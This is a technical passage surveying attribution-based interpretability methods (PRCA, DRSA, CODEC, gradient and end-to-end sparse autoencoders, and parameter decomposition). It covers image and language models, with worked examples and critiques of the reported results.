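*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) expresses a layer's total attribution for one input as *a* · *c*, where *a* is the vector of the layer's activations and *c* is a "context vector" that describes how the rest of the network responds to them. Several attribution rules have this form. For activation times gradient, *c* is the gradient. For integrated gradients from zero, it is the average gradient along the path, and for relevance propagation it is each unit's relevance divided by its activation. Shapley values do not have this form, so the paper computes them for whole channels and adds a step of relevance propagation.

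A direction *u* of length 1 then has the relevance

*R* = (*u* · *a*)(*u* · *c*)

This is the earlier rule for a factor's attribution, a loading times a dot product with the gradient, but the loading is now the projection of the activations onto *u*. A group can also contain several perpendicular directions, stacked as the columns of a matrix *U*, and its relevance is then (*Uᵀa*) · (*Uᵀc*). If perpendicular groups together span the whole layer, their relevances add up to exactly *a* · *c*.

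### Principal relevant component analysis

Principal component analysis, in the version that does not subtract averages, looks for the direction with the largest average (*u* · *a*)². Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) replaces one of the two activation terms with the network's response:

- PCA: maximize the average of (*u* · *a*)²
- PRCA: maximize the average of (*u* · *a*)(*u* · *c*)

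PCA and PRCA both have exact solutions. PCA takes the leading eigenvectors of the average of *aaᵀ*, and PRCA takes those of the average of *acᵀ* + *caᵀ*. The two methods coincide when the context vector *c* equals the activation vector *a*.

PRCA can give weight to activity that does not affect the output, although Chormai and colleagues present it as a way to ignore such activity. In the four-input example from earlier, the target is 3*h*₂ − 2*h*₃, and *h*₁ is always 4 but has no effect. PRCA's best direction is about (0.67, 0.70, −0.26), which gives *h*₁ nearly as much weight as *h*₂. This direction scores well because *h*₁ makes the projected activation large, while *h*₂ and *h*₃ make the projected gradient large.

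As a result, the direction's average relevance is about 7.8, although the average output is only 0.75. The remaining directions have a total relevance of about −7.1. On input 1, removing the direction lowers the target from 6 to −4.6, a drop equal to its relevance of 10.6. But the edit also changes *h*₂ from 2 to −0.84, a negative value that a ReLU layer cannot produce. Removing a PRCA direction can therefore have a large effect even if the direction is not a share of the output in any ordinary sense.

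Real networks show the same pattern. In an earlier version of their paper, Chormai and colleagues studied 50 ImageNet classes, using 500 training images per class and 20 positions from each image. They learned one direction per class and measured its average contribution to the class score on new images. The table gives results for VGG16 and NFNet-F0, two image classifiers.

| Direction | VGG16, relevance propagation | NFNet-F0, relevance propagation | VGG16, Shapley values |
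|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Most relevant single channel | 0.97 | 0.30 | 1.12 |
| PCA | 1.81 | −2.22 | 21.81 |
| PRCA | 13.63 | 11.29 | 44.76 |
| Whole layer | 11.47 | 6.57 | 17.23 |

PRCA was bound to do well because the table measures what PRCA maximizes, as Chormai and colleagues acknowledge. In every column, a single PRCA direction contributes more than the whole layer, shown in the last row, so everything outside that direction must contribute a negative total. Chormai and colleagues read this as a clean separation of positive from negative evidence. This may be partly right, but the four-input example shows that a tilted direction can also create opposing totals that no individual channel has.

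### Several subspaces at once

PRCA finds what supports a class overall and does not divide it into distinct reasons. For that, Chormai and colleagues introduced disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), which splits the layer into *K* perpendicular groups of directions. For group *k* on example *n*, let *R⁺ₖₙ* be the relevance if it is positive and zero otherwise. DRSA maximizes

M^½ₖ [ M²ₙ [ *R⁺ₖₙ* ] ]

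where M^*p* raises each number to the power *p*, takes the average, and then takes the *p*-th root.

The inner mean favours groups that matter a lot on some examples over groups that matter moderately on all of them. Relevances of 8 and 0 on two examples give 5.7, while 4 and 4 give 4. The outer mean favours balance between groups. Without it, one group could take nearly all the relevance. Two groups with inner scores of 9 and 1 give 4, while scores of 5 and 5 give 5.

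DRSA has no exact solution. The algorithm starts from random perpendicular directions, adjusts them slightly to increase the objective, makes them perpendicular again, and repeats. Different starting directions can therefore produce different results, as with NMF.

Chormai and colleagues compared DRSA with DSA, the same algorithm with the context vector replaced by the activations. This comparison isolates the effect of using attributions much better than the CoinRun one did. They used four groups per class and measured how much the groups' heatmaps differed in the pixels they highlighted, scaling the scores so that random groups scored 1. On VGG16 with relevance propagation, DRSA scored 3.28, DSA scored 2.27, and groups of channels matched to labelled concepts scored 1.84. On NFNet-F0, DRSA scored 14.40 and DSA scored 8.52.

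These differences are large, but the score rises with the size of the relevances, which DRSA maximizes, so part of the gain may reflect larger relevances instead of cleaner separation. Heatmaps that cover different pixels also may not correspond to different computations inside the network.

#### A watermark, butterflies and a manipulated heatmap

A more practical test used a known flaw in VGG16. The network takes Chinese-character watermarks as evidence for the class "carton", because many training images of cartons have them. Researchers call this kind of reliance on accidental cues a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

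Chormai and colleagues ran DRSA on the "carton" class with four groups, looked at a few examples, and saw that one group highlighted the watermark. That group's relevance separated watermarked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.909, meaning that a random watermarked image scored higher than a random clean one about 91% of the time. SpRAy, an older method that clusters whole heatmaps of pixel attributions, reached 0.842 with its best cluster.

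They then subtracted the group's unusually high relevance from the "carton" score. The test used cartons and four similar classes, with watermarks added to a quarter of the non-carton images. The watermarks reduced accuracy from about 82% to 76%, and the subtraction recovered 3.6 percentage points. Retraining the network's last layer on watermarked images recovered 4.8, but someone has to make those images first. This is a good result for a method that needs no labels for the flaw, although a person still had to recognize the watermark.

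Groups can also recur across classes. Chormai and colleagues analysed six kinds of butterfly together and learned eight groups. One captured a texture of white dots found on both monarchs and admirals, while another captured orange and black wing patterns specific to monarchs.

In a third application, they altered images of Tibetan terriers imperceptibly so that the heatmap changed to match that of an unrelated image while the class score stayed about the same. The part of the heatmap from the first PRCA direction remained closer to the original than to that of the unrelated image. They tested only one class at one layer, so it is unclear how general the result is.

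### How CODEC works

DRSA learned four groups for one class, or eight for six classes. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, learned a single set of groups for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They write that earlier work on contributions had not examined how groups of units act together, but the CoinRun study and the work on relevant subspaces had both done so. Their work is new in its scale and in the tests they ran on the result.

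For each layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and take the network's highest class score as the target.
2. Compute every hidden unit's contribution by integrated gradients with 10 steps.
3. Add up the contributions over positions, which leaves one number per channel.
4. Set the negative contributions to zero.
5. Train a sparse autoencoder to rebuild each image's list of channel contributions.

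The method in the supplement integrates along the curve of hidden activations, which gives the conductance of Dhamdhere and colleagues. Computing the contributions for all layers took about 4.1 hours on one graphics card, compared with 1.3 hours for a version of activation times gradient. Training an autoencoder took another three to seven minutes per layer.

CODEC calls its factors modes. The standard dictionary has three times as many modes as the layer has channels, and a mode's channel weights cannot be negative. The loss is squared error plus a small penalty that keeps the modes themselves sparse. The encoder restricts each loading to the range from 0 to 1 and sets it to zero if it falls below 0.9. Each mode is therefore either off or almost fully on for a given image, unlike an NMF factor, whose loading can take any size.

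The autoencoders accounted for an average of 85% of the variance in the contributions (*R²* = 0.85), compared with 84% for autoencoders trained on activations. So contributions were about as easy to compress as activations. Changing the random seed made almost no difference to the combined modes for each class. Reconstruction was worse when the dictionary was no larger than the number of channels or when the threshold was as high as 0.9, the standard setting.

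CODEC keeps only positive contributions, so its modes leave out anything that contributed negatively to the predicted class, and a mode's size is not its share of the score.

The order of steps 3 and 4 matters too, because positive and negative values within a channel cancel if the analyst sums before dropping the negatives. The supplement's general formula sums first, but the supplement describes separating the signs first in a later transformer experiment.

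### Sparsity, sign and dimensionality

Before training any autoencoder, Melander and colleagues compared the sparsity of the raw contributions and the activations using the Hoyer index, which is 0 when all channels have equal values and 1 when only one channel is nonzero. Contributions were sparser than activations at every layer, and became more so with depth. An active channel often contributes little to the top score, as expected from the distinction between detecting and driving.

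Unexpectedly, early-layer channels with large positive contributions at some positions usually also had large negative ones elsewhere. This link weakened through the network, and late channels' contributions tended to have mostly one sign. Melander and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that early channels must add in some places and subtract in others to remove redundancy between neighbouring edges and textures, which are highly correlated. The autoencoders received only positive contributions, so the modes cannot show which groups of channels oppose each other.

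To measure dimensionality, they averaged each channel's values over the images of each class and counted the principal components needed to reach 95% of the variance. The count was higher in later layers for both activations and contributions, and higher for contributions than for activations. The choice of target complicates this comparison, because the averages for different classes mostly describe contributions to different scores.

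### Class correlations and the choice of target

Melander and colleagues compared contributions with activations mainly by how well their modes matched class labels. They correlated each mode's loadings over the 50,000 images with a list that has a 1 for images of a class and a 0 for all others. Modes from contributions correlated with classes more strongly than modes from activations, especially in the middle layers. They also correlated more strongly than individual channels did. Melander and colleagues stress that the autoencoder had no access to the labels.

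However, the contributions already contain information about the predicted class, because step 1 explains each image's own top score. Suppose a layer has two channels, and the score of class A is *h*₁ and the score of class B is *h*₂. One image has activations (5.1, 5.0) and another has (5.0, 5.1), so the network assigns the first to A and the second to B, each by a margin of only 0.1.

| Image | Activations | Contributions to the top score |
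|---|---|---|
| Predicted A | 5.1, 5.0 | 5.1, 0 |
| Predicted B | 5.0, 5.1 | 0, 5.1 |

Factorizing the activations would put both images in the same group, but factorizing the contributions would separate them perfectly, because the first image's contributions use the weights for class A and the second's use those for class B. This would happen even if both images had activations of exactly (5, 5) and the analyst had picked a class for each at random, since the contributions would be (5, 0) or (0, 5) depending only on the pick.

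Some of the higher correlation must therefore come from the target, but the paper does not measure how much. As a control, an analyst could explain a randomly chosen class for every image, retrain the autoencoder, and measure how strongly the modes correlate with the chosen classes. Using the sum of all class scores as the target for every image would also avoid the problem. Melander and colleagues tried that target, along with entropy and others, but only to compare where contributions fall in an image. Entropy would not be a clean control because, for a confident prediction, the gradient of entropy mainly contrasts the top class with competing classes.

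They also tried the difference between the two highest scores as the target. Contributions to it were about as sparse, and autoencoders reconstructed them with an *R²* above 0.85 in the four layers tested. But this target still depends on the predicted class, so the question remains open.

### Removing channels and keeping only a few

The ablation tests are better evidence because they measure what the network does after an edit. For each class, Melander and colleagues took the mode with the highest correlation, removed the channels with the largest weights in it, and measured accuracy on that class and on another class chosen at random. They also ran the reverse test, which they call preservation, where they kept only the selected channels.

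Removing 2% of channels, chosen from the two modes most correlated with the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. Across all 1,000 classes, choosing channels by contribution modes rather than activation modes destroyed accuracy on a class with fewer removals. Ablation became sharply more effective between the sixth and seventh of the network's 16 blocks. Removing channels chosen from modes that correlated with dogs in general, in blocks 12 to 15, eliminated the network's ability to classify dogs.

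The preservation results are harder to interpret. With only the selected channels left, the network was accurate on the chosen class and failed on the others. A network that answered "black widow" for every image would show the same pattern of per-class accuracy, and keeping only channels that raise one class's score could easily produce such a network.

The objection about targets applies only partly to the ablation results. Removing irrelevant channels would not make a network fail on black widows, whatever target the analyst chose, so the selected channels must matter. But Melander and colleagues selected each mode by its correlation with the class. If activation modes correlate less with the class for the reasons above, the test starts with a poorer match for each class when it uses activation modes.

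The results also do not show that the autoencoder was necessary. A much simpler method would average the contributions over images of black widows and remove the channels with the highest averages. The paper compares the best "panda" mode with such a class average and finds a correlation of 0.6, but does not run the ablation with the averages. Another baseline would take the activation modes and rank their channels by contribution. Without these baselines, we know that contributions help locate the channels a class depends on, but not how much grouping the contributions adds.

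### The vision transformer

Melander and colleagues also applied CODEC to ViT-B, a transformer that splits an image into patches and processes them as tokens. They treated each token as a position and each hidden dimension as a channel. Ablation was less effective overall than in ResNet-50. They suggest that summing over tokens may not suit a transformer, which has no built-in tendency to treat every position alike.

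Though weaker, this result is the most useful for judging the comparison. In the residual stream and the attention layers, activation modes correlated with classes more than contribution modes did. Yet removing channels from contribution modes damaged the chosen class more selectively, especially in late layers of the residual stream, where removing channels from activation modes hurt other classes more than the chosen one. The advantage of contributions in ablation therefore doesn't depend on a higher correlation with class labels. Nor does explaining the top class guarantee a higher correlation, although the target here was the probability after the softmax, which shrinks the contributions of confident predictions and could have weakened the correlation.

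The results call for caution because each of the six trials per layer used ten classes with ten images each, and because the activation autoencoder may have been at a disadvantage. Residual-stream activations can be negative, but Melander and colleagues used their ResNet-50 settings, which included non-negative modes. If that constraint applied here, the autoencoder could not represent negative activations. It would therefore miss dimensions that support the class through a negative activation and a negative gradient. Melander and colleagues suggest that the most active dimensions in late layers may inhibit the class they represent, as some neurons in the eye do. The sign constraint is a simpler possible explanation to rule out first.

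Removing a whole block of neurons or attention heads reduced performance by only about 10%, because the residual stream carries information past it. Contribution modes still did better than activation modes in these layers, but neither could have much effect.

### Mapping modes back to the image

Knowing which channels belong to a mode does not tell us what they respond to. CODEC therefore traces each mode back to the pixels. For pixel *i* and the set of channels in mode *m*, the map is

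*Cᵢ* = *xᵢ* × Σⱼ (∂*F*/∂*hⱼ*)(∂*hⱼ*/∂*xᵢ*)

where *xᵢ* is the pixel's value and the sum runs over the mode's selected channels at every position. An ordinary heatmap would sum over the whole layer, so this keeps only the influence that passes through one mode.

Two modes in the seventh layer correlated with the class "violin". Their maps highlighted features such as shiny wood and hands, including in images of other classes. This suggests that the network can reuse a mode across classes. Melander and colleagues showed selected examples and did not ask people to identify the features.

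The maps use the gradient at the actual image because integrated gradients would take more computation. They therefore divide up a different quantity from the one used to define the modes. For display, the software discards negative values, smooths the maps and increases their contrast.

### A model of the retina

CODEC came from a neuroscience laboratory, and its last application is to a network that predicts how a retina responds to natural scenes. The network has three layers, with eight channels in each of the first two, and predicts the firing of 4 to 17 ganglion cells, which carry signals from the eye to the brain. Earlier work found that its hidden units correlate with recordings from real cells inside the retina that were not used in training.

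There is no top class here, so the target is the surprisal of the whole response, −log₂ *P*, which is high when the firing pattern is unusual. A positive contribution raises the surprisal. Different modes drove the cells at different times. When several modes were active together, the light pattern a cell was most sensitive to depended on the combination. Grouping the cells by the modes that drove them gave three clusters, which were very similar in both layers.

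This application avoids the problem with class labels because every input has the same target. Melander and colleagues offer the modes as hypotheses about which cells act together. Experiments on real tissue still need to test these hypotheses, so the application does not yet show how a retina works.

The supplement also includes a language model, Gemma-3n, but only to time the calculation of contributions. For a 128-token text, a version of activation times gradient took about 0.7 seconds and integrated gradients took about 8 seconds. Melander and colleagues did not train an autoencoder on the results, so CODEC has not yet found a mode in a language model. No independent replication of its results on image classifiers appears to have been published by October 2026.

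### Clustering attributions in language models

Other recent work clusters parts of language models by their attributions instead of factorizing the attributions, so each part belongs to exactly one group. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes each neuron by two lists. One gives each input token's contribution to the neuron's activation, and the other gives the neuron's contribution to each of the most likely next tokens. Two neurons are similar if their input lists, treated as vectors, point in similar directions and their output lists do too.

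The method sets negative similarities to zero and then combines the two similarities with a harmonic mean. If two neurons have a similarity of 0.9 in their inputs and 0.1 in their effects, an ordinary average gives 0.5, while the harmonic mean gives 0.18. Neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions therefore end up in different groups. The method averages these values over all prompts in which both neurons matter, then splits the neurons into groups where the similarities are weakest.

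On questions about state capitals in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with 16 clusters, only 0.1% of the pairs of neurons within a cluster had completely opposed effects. This figure is low partly because the similarity measure rules out most such pairs. K-means on the same lists gave 14.4%, and one of its clusters tended to contain most of the neurons. A standard measure of how distinct clusters are, which runs from −1 to 1, gave 0.07 with 16 clusters and 0.19 with 64. The boundaries between groups are therefore blurred, and which side of a boundary a neuron falls on may not mean much.

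Two other methods form groups without using attributions. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) clusters the activations of VGG16 into eight groups per layer, then measures how much relevance passes through pairs of clusters. *NeurFlow* (2025) groups neurons that respond to similar visual features.

Any method that pools many inputs may mix different mechanisms, so an analyst can also cluster the inputs. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, demonstrated the problem by combining two tasks in one dataset: addition, and recalling which object a text had placed in which box. They averaged the attributions over all examples and kept the top 5% of connections between components, a subnetwork called a circuit. They then scored how much of the model's performance each circuit preserved, where 1 is all and 0 is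 none.

| Circuit found from | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, mixed equally | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit's high score did not show that the model used one mechanism for both tasks, because 15% of the circuit's connections appeared only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit.

The same can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as active and passive versions of a sentence. Each variant's circuit also worked on the other in only 43 pairs. To address this, they first cluster the examples by their attributions, then find a separate circuit for each cluster. The resulting circuits worked on different sets of examples, which suggests that the clusters reflect real differences in how the model processes the examples. Rai and colleagues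 treat the clusters as hypotheses to test.

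## Learning components by their effect on the output

The methods described so far group the contributions of components that already exist, such as channels or neurons. Researchers have also learned the components themselves, using a training objective that includes their effect on the output. They did this first for dictionaries of features and later for pieces of a network's weights. In the work on weights, attributions turned out to be a poor training signal, and researchers replaced them with direct tests of the effect of removing components.

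### A dictionary with sparse attributions

Six years after the 2018 article, Olah returned to attributions in a short proposal with three colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They called the method "attribution dictionary learning" and published it in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). An ordinary SAE learns from activations alone and ignores gradients and weights. Olah and his colleagues argued that this misses half of what a feature is, because a feature represents something the network has detected in the input and also affects what the network does next. They wanted both roles to be sparse, so that few features represent each input and few of those affect the output.

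Let *h* be a layer's activations, *z* the list of feature activations, and *D* the dictionary, with one column for each feature's direction. The reconstruction is *ĥ* = *Dz*. The target is the language model's loss on the next token, and *g* is its gradient with respect to *h*. The proposal minimizes

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁ + α‖*z* ⊙ *Dᵀg*‖₁ + β|(*h* − *ĥ*) · *g*|

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The first two terms are those of an ordinary SAE, reconstruction error and a penalty on feature activations. The third adds up the absolute attributions of the features. The fourth is the attribution that the features leave unexplained.

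As with any factor, the gradient for feature *i* is the dot product of its direction *dᵢ* with *g*, because raising the feature moves the reconstruction along *dᵢ*. The vector *Dᵀg* contains these gradients for all the features. Computing it takes one backward pass through the language model to get *g* and one matrix multiplication, however large the dictionary is.

For example, suppose a layer has activations (3.5, 1) and the gradient is (2, −1). Two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have activations of 3 and 1, so the reconstruction misses (0.5, 0). The features' attributions are 6 and −1, and the unexplained attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The three attributions sum to 6, which equals *h* · *g*. The third term is α × 7 and the fourth is β × 1.

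The fourth term targets the failure in the earlier four-input example, where what the activation factor left out lay almost exactly along the gradient.

The third term is less obviously useful. If the features explain all of the attribution, their attributions have a fixed sum. One feature contributing 6 has the same absolute total as six features contributing 1 each, so the penalty does not favour the sparser solution. It increases only when contributions have opposite signs. For example, 8 and −2 also sum to 6, but their absolute total is 10. The term therefore mainly discourages cancellation, which could remove spurious pairs of opposing features. But if evidence for and against an output often occurs together, the term could also cause the dictionary to merge the two into one feature.

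Olah and his colleagues briefly tried the objective in a one-layer transformer. At first glance, the features seemed about as good as ordinary ones. The researchers did not consider this result decisive and presented the idea as an open problem. A one-layer model is also a weak test because it does little computation between the features and the output, which leaves few ways for a feature to be active without affecting the output.

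Another experiment in the same collection shows that ordinary SAE features already work fairly well as actions. Jack Lindsey trained an SAE on the third layer of a four-layer transformer, then removed or doubled one feature at a time. These changes generally increased the model's loss more than control changes with similar statistics did. A dictionary that learns from attributions therefore has to improve on features that already influence the output more than chance.

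### Choosing features by their gradients

*Features that Make a Difference* uses gradients in a simpler way. Its gradient SAE still trains on reconstruction error, and uses the gradient only to decide which features may be active. It modifies the TopK SAE, which keeps the *k* largest feature activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. The gradient SAE instead keeps the *k* features with the largest values of

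*zᵢ* × (1 + β|*dᵢ* · *g*|)

If two features have activations of 5 and 2 and gradients of 0 and 3, they score 5 and 8 with β = 1, and the second ranks higher. Only the highest-scoring features receive training updates, so over time the dictionary shifts towards directions that affect the loss.

The experiments set β to 100,000. The average gradient along a feature's direction was only 0.00002 to 0.00003 in the layer used for most tests, so even with this large β, the term in brackets was typically 3 or 4. Both activation and attribution therefore affected the choice. When β was too large, both the reconstruction and the model's loss got worse.

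The main experiments used the seventh layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. With the same number of active features, gradient SAEs reconstructed activations about as accurately as TopK SAEs. Replacing the original activations with the gradient SAEs' reconstructions raised the model's loss slightly less than using the TopK reconstructions, and the same was true in larger versions of GPT-2. With 32 features active per token, 34% of the gradient SAE's features were dead (inactive for five consecutive batches), compared with 43% of the TopK SAE's.

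The loss comparison slightly favours the gradient SAE because its encoder selects features using the gradient of the loss on the actual next token. This gradient contains information about the correct answer, much as CODEC's contributions contain information about the predicted class. Features selected for one token should better preserve the model's prediction of that token. Because the encoder needs the gradient, using the finished dictionary also requires a backward pass for every text.

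The steering results do not have this problem, since steering uses only the learned directions. On average, adding a gradient SAE feature's direction to the activations raised the probability of the tokens it points towards more than five times as much as adding a TopK SAE feature's direction did. It also raised the probability of other tokens less. The strongest features in the two dictionaries were about equally strong, but the gradient SAE's average was higher because fewer of its features had no effect. Three human raters found the two SAEs' features about equally interpretable.

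Two weaknesses remain. The gradient SAE's features cluster in the most influential directions, which may mean that the dictionary splits one feature into several. Also, small changes to a model's usual activations may have almost no effect in some directions, even though larger changes do. A gradient would miss such a direction, just as it misses a saturated unit.

### Training on the model's output

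Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, did without attributions altogether. They put the SAE's reconstruction into the language model, ran the remaining layers, and compared the resulting next-token probabilities *ŷ* with the original ones, *y*. The language model's weights stay fixed, and the SAE minimizes

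KL(*ŷ*, *y*) + φ‖*z*‖₁

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero when they are identical. This objective does not require the reconstruction to resemble the original activations.

This is still closely related to attribution. If the reconstruction error *e* = *h* − *ĥ* is small, then

KL ≈ ½ Σₜ *pₜ* (*e* · *gₜ*)²

where *pₜ* is the model's probability for token *t* and *gₜ* is the gradient of log *pₜ*. Each term is the squared unexplained attribution for one possible next token. The proposal from Anthropic penalized this quantity only for the token that actually came next, while end-to-end training averages it over every token the model considers possible. It therefore doesn't use the answer. Because training runs the real network instead of relying on the approximation, it also accounts for the effects of large errors.

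Braun and colleagues compared three SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small. They chose SAEs that increased the model's loss by similar amounts from its original value of 3.139.

| SAE trains on | Active features per token | Features in use | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at its own layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Model's output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Model's output and activations at later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

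The ordinary SAE needed about two and a half times as many active features to reach the same loss as the SAE trained only on the output. With equal numbers of active features, the SAE trained end to end increased the loss by less than 45% as much as the ordinary one. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but giving the ordinary SAE a larger dictionary or twice as much data did not noticeably narrow the gap. Much of an ordinary dictionary therefore seems to describe activity that has little effect on the output.

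The risk is that the new activations produce the right output through different computations in later layers. Training on the output alone left much larger errors in the activations of every later layer, which suggests that this happened. The learned features also changed with the random seed. The third SAE in the table reduces the errors by adding their squares at all later layers to the objective. Its errors in the last layers were very close to those of the ordinary SAE, and its features were at least as interpretable. However, the extra term may also bring back some features that matter little to the output.

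Training on the output also doesn't guarantee features that strongly influence it, because an SAE can preserve the output by using directions that the model itself rarely uses. *Features that Make a Difference* describes end-to-end features as apparently less influential than ordinary ones, and cites a hypothesis that they exploit activations outside the model's usual range.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

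All these dictionaries describe activations, which are the results of a computation. *Attribution-based parameter decomposition* (APD), the method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, tries to separate the computations themselves. It treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and writes that vector as a sum of components. Each component is a complete set of weights for the same network, ideally with most of them zero.

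The components have to meet three requirements:

- **Faithfulness:** together they add up to the original weights.
- **Minimality:** the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- **Simplicity:** each spans few layers and has low rank, meaning that its matrices read from and write to few independent directions.

Each of these criteria is easy to meet alone. Treating the whole network as a single component gives a faithful decomposition, but that component isn't simple. Splitting the network into individual weights gives very simple components, but most inputs would require a huge number of them.

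Attributions enter through minimality. For each batch of inputs, training works as follows:

1. Run the original network and compute the gradient of each output with respect to every weight.
2. Combine these gradients with each component to estimate how much the component matters on each input.
3. Keep the components with the largest attributions, up to a fixed number for the batch, and add them up to form a smaller set of weights.
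4. Run the network with only these weights, and adjust them so that its output matches the original.

Two further losses penalize components that do not add up to the original weights and components whose rank is too high.

A network with two weights shows why this training separates mechanisms. Let the output be 3*x*₁ + 2*x*₂, so the weight vector is (3, 2). The components (3, 0) and (0, 2) add up to it, as do two copies of (1.5, 1). On the input (1, 0), the gradient with respect to the weights is (1, 0), so the first pair has attributions of 3 and 0 and the second pair has 1.5 and 1.5. If only one component may stay active, the first pair gives the correct output of 3 and the second gives 1.5. Training therefore favours the first pair, which keeps the two computations separate.

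#### Toy models with known answers

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* tested APD on small networks where the right components seemed clear in advance. The first network compresses five inputs into two hidden units and is trained to reconstruct them. Most inputs are zero at any given time, so the network can store all five by giving each its own direction in the two-dimensional space. These directions are the columns of its weight matrix. When only one input is active, the network needs only that input's column, so there should be five components with one column each. Singular value decomposition could find at most two components, because the matrix has only two rows.

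APD found the five columns. The columns it learned had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 with the true ones, where 1 means an identical direction, but were only about 89% as long. In a larger version with 40 inputs and 10 hidden units, the similarity was 0.996 and the lengths were about 94% of the true ones.

The second network computes *x* + ReLU(*x*) for each of 100 inputs but has only 50 neurons, so it spreads each computation over several of them. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions. To test these components, the researchers repeatedly removed half of them. The error stayed small when they kept the components for the active inputs and grew much larger when they removed those components. But some components also computed part of a second function, and removing those caused larger errors.

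A third network split the 50 neurons between two layers. APD still found components that each computed one function across both layers, which a dictionary for a single layer cannot find. But more of its components mixed two functions.

Requiring the components to add up to the weights also helps prevent feature splitting. A larger SAE dictionary can always divide a feature into narrower ones, such as a dog feature into one for each breed, even if the network treats all the breeds alike. In APD, extra components of this kind would prevent the sum from matching the original weights.

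#### Cost and sensitivity

APD is impractical for real models. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network, so the total memory could grow with the square of the number of weights. In the worst case, a network with a million weights would require storing a trillion numbers.

APD often needed extensive tuning even on toy models. The hardest setting to choose was the number of active components, which nobody knows in advance for a real network. Several components share one computation if the number is too high, and one component performs several computations if it is too low. In the smallest network, APD worked only when the attributions came from the sum of the components instead of the original network, a change that did not help elsewhere.

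### Replacing attributions with random removal

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), who had all worked on APD, revised the method in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* and dropped its attribution step. They argue that attribution errors do more damage during training than when someone is only reading an explanation. If a wrong attribution activates the wrong component, training adjusts that component to produce the output, which reinforces the mistake. Components outside the top few receive no training signal on that input, so they can't correct it.

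Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) also uses much smaller components. Each one is a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix, so it responds to one input direction and writes to one output direction. A matrix with 768 columns and 3,072 rows has about 2.4 million entries, but a rank-one piece of it can be described with 3,840 numbers. A mechanism that needs several directions or layers consists of several components, which an analyst groups afterwards.

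For each piece, SPD trains a small network to predict its causal importance on the current input, a number *cᵢ* from 0 to 1. Training then works as follows:

1. For each piece, draw a random multiplier between *cᵢ* and 1.
2. Multiply every piece by its multiplier and run the network.
3. Penalize any difference from the original output.
4. Penalize the importances themselves, by adding up *cᵢᵖ* for some power *p*.

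A piece with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength. A piece with an importance of 0 has its strength drawn at random, anywhere from none to full, so the output has to stay about the same whatever strength is drawn. The last penalty lowers the importances, and the third step raises them again for pieces that the network's output depends on. Gradients still train everything, but the method no longer uses them to estimate which pieces matter.

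In the earlier two-unit example, each unit supplies 1 and the target is their sum capped at 1. Both gradient attributions are zero, so APD would have no basis for keeping either unit. Under SPD, the output stays at 1 for every draw as long as the two importances add up to at least 1. Importances of 1 and 0 satisfy this, and so do 0.5 and 0.5. The first pair has the lower penalty if *p* is below 1, and the second does if *p* is above 1. Learned importance therefore avoids the saturation problem, but how it is divided between redundant components can still depend on the researcher's choice of *p*.

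Importances also have no sign and do not add up to the target, so they are not shares of the output. A piece with an importance of 1 might supply most of the output or only a small but necessary correction. Bushnaq and colleagues describe their method as something like learning to predict attributions, but importances lack the property that lets us add attributions within a group.

#### Results on the toy models

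SPD recovered the columns of the first toy network almost perfectly. The cosine similarity was 1.000 for both sizes of the network, and the lengths were 99% and 101% of the true ones. The researchers then added an identity matrix, which passes the two hidden values on unchanged, to the middle of the network. APD failed on this version, but SPD found the five columns plus two pieces for the identity matrix, the fewest that can represent it.

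On the network with 100 functions and 50 neurons, APD had divided the neurons' output weights into about 100 components, one for each function. SPD instead found 50 pieces that were active together on almost every input, which makes them effectively one component. Bushnaq and colleagues consider APD's result wrong and attribute it to a poor choice of the number of active components.

They are probably right, since SPD's pieces reproduced the original computation more cleanly. But they were unsure of the correct answer for this matrix beforehand, so this was not a test against a known solution. SPD itself also splits the output weights into roughly one piece per function when the penalty on importance is too high, but it then reconstructs the output poorly, so the researcher can at least tell that something is wrong. In networks with two or three layers, the results also depended on the random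 seed.

Other methods for decomposing weights rely on gradients. Bushnaq and colleagues describe one by Chrisman and colleagues, which looks for low-rank pieces of the weights that can reconstruct the gradient on each input from a few coefficients. Matena and Raffel apply non-negative factorization to each example's Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to its weights. Both methods are closer to factoring gradients than to factoring attributions, because they describe how small changes to the weights would affect the output.

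### A small language model

As of October 2026, the largest language model to have its weights decomposed appears to be one with four layers and 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained this model on ordinary text and decomposed all 24 weight matrices in its attention layers and neuron blocks.

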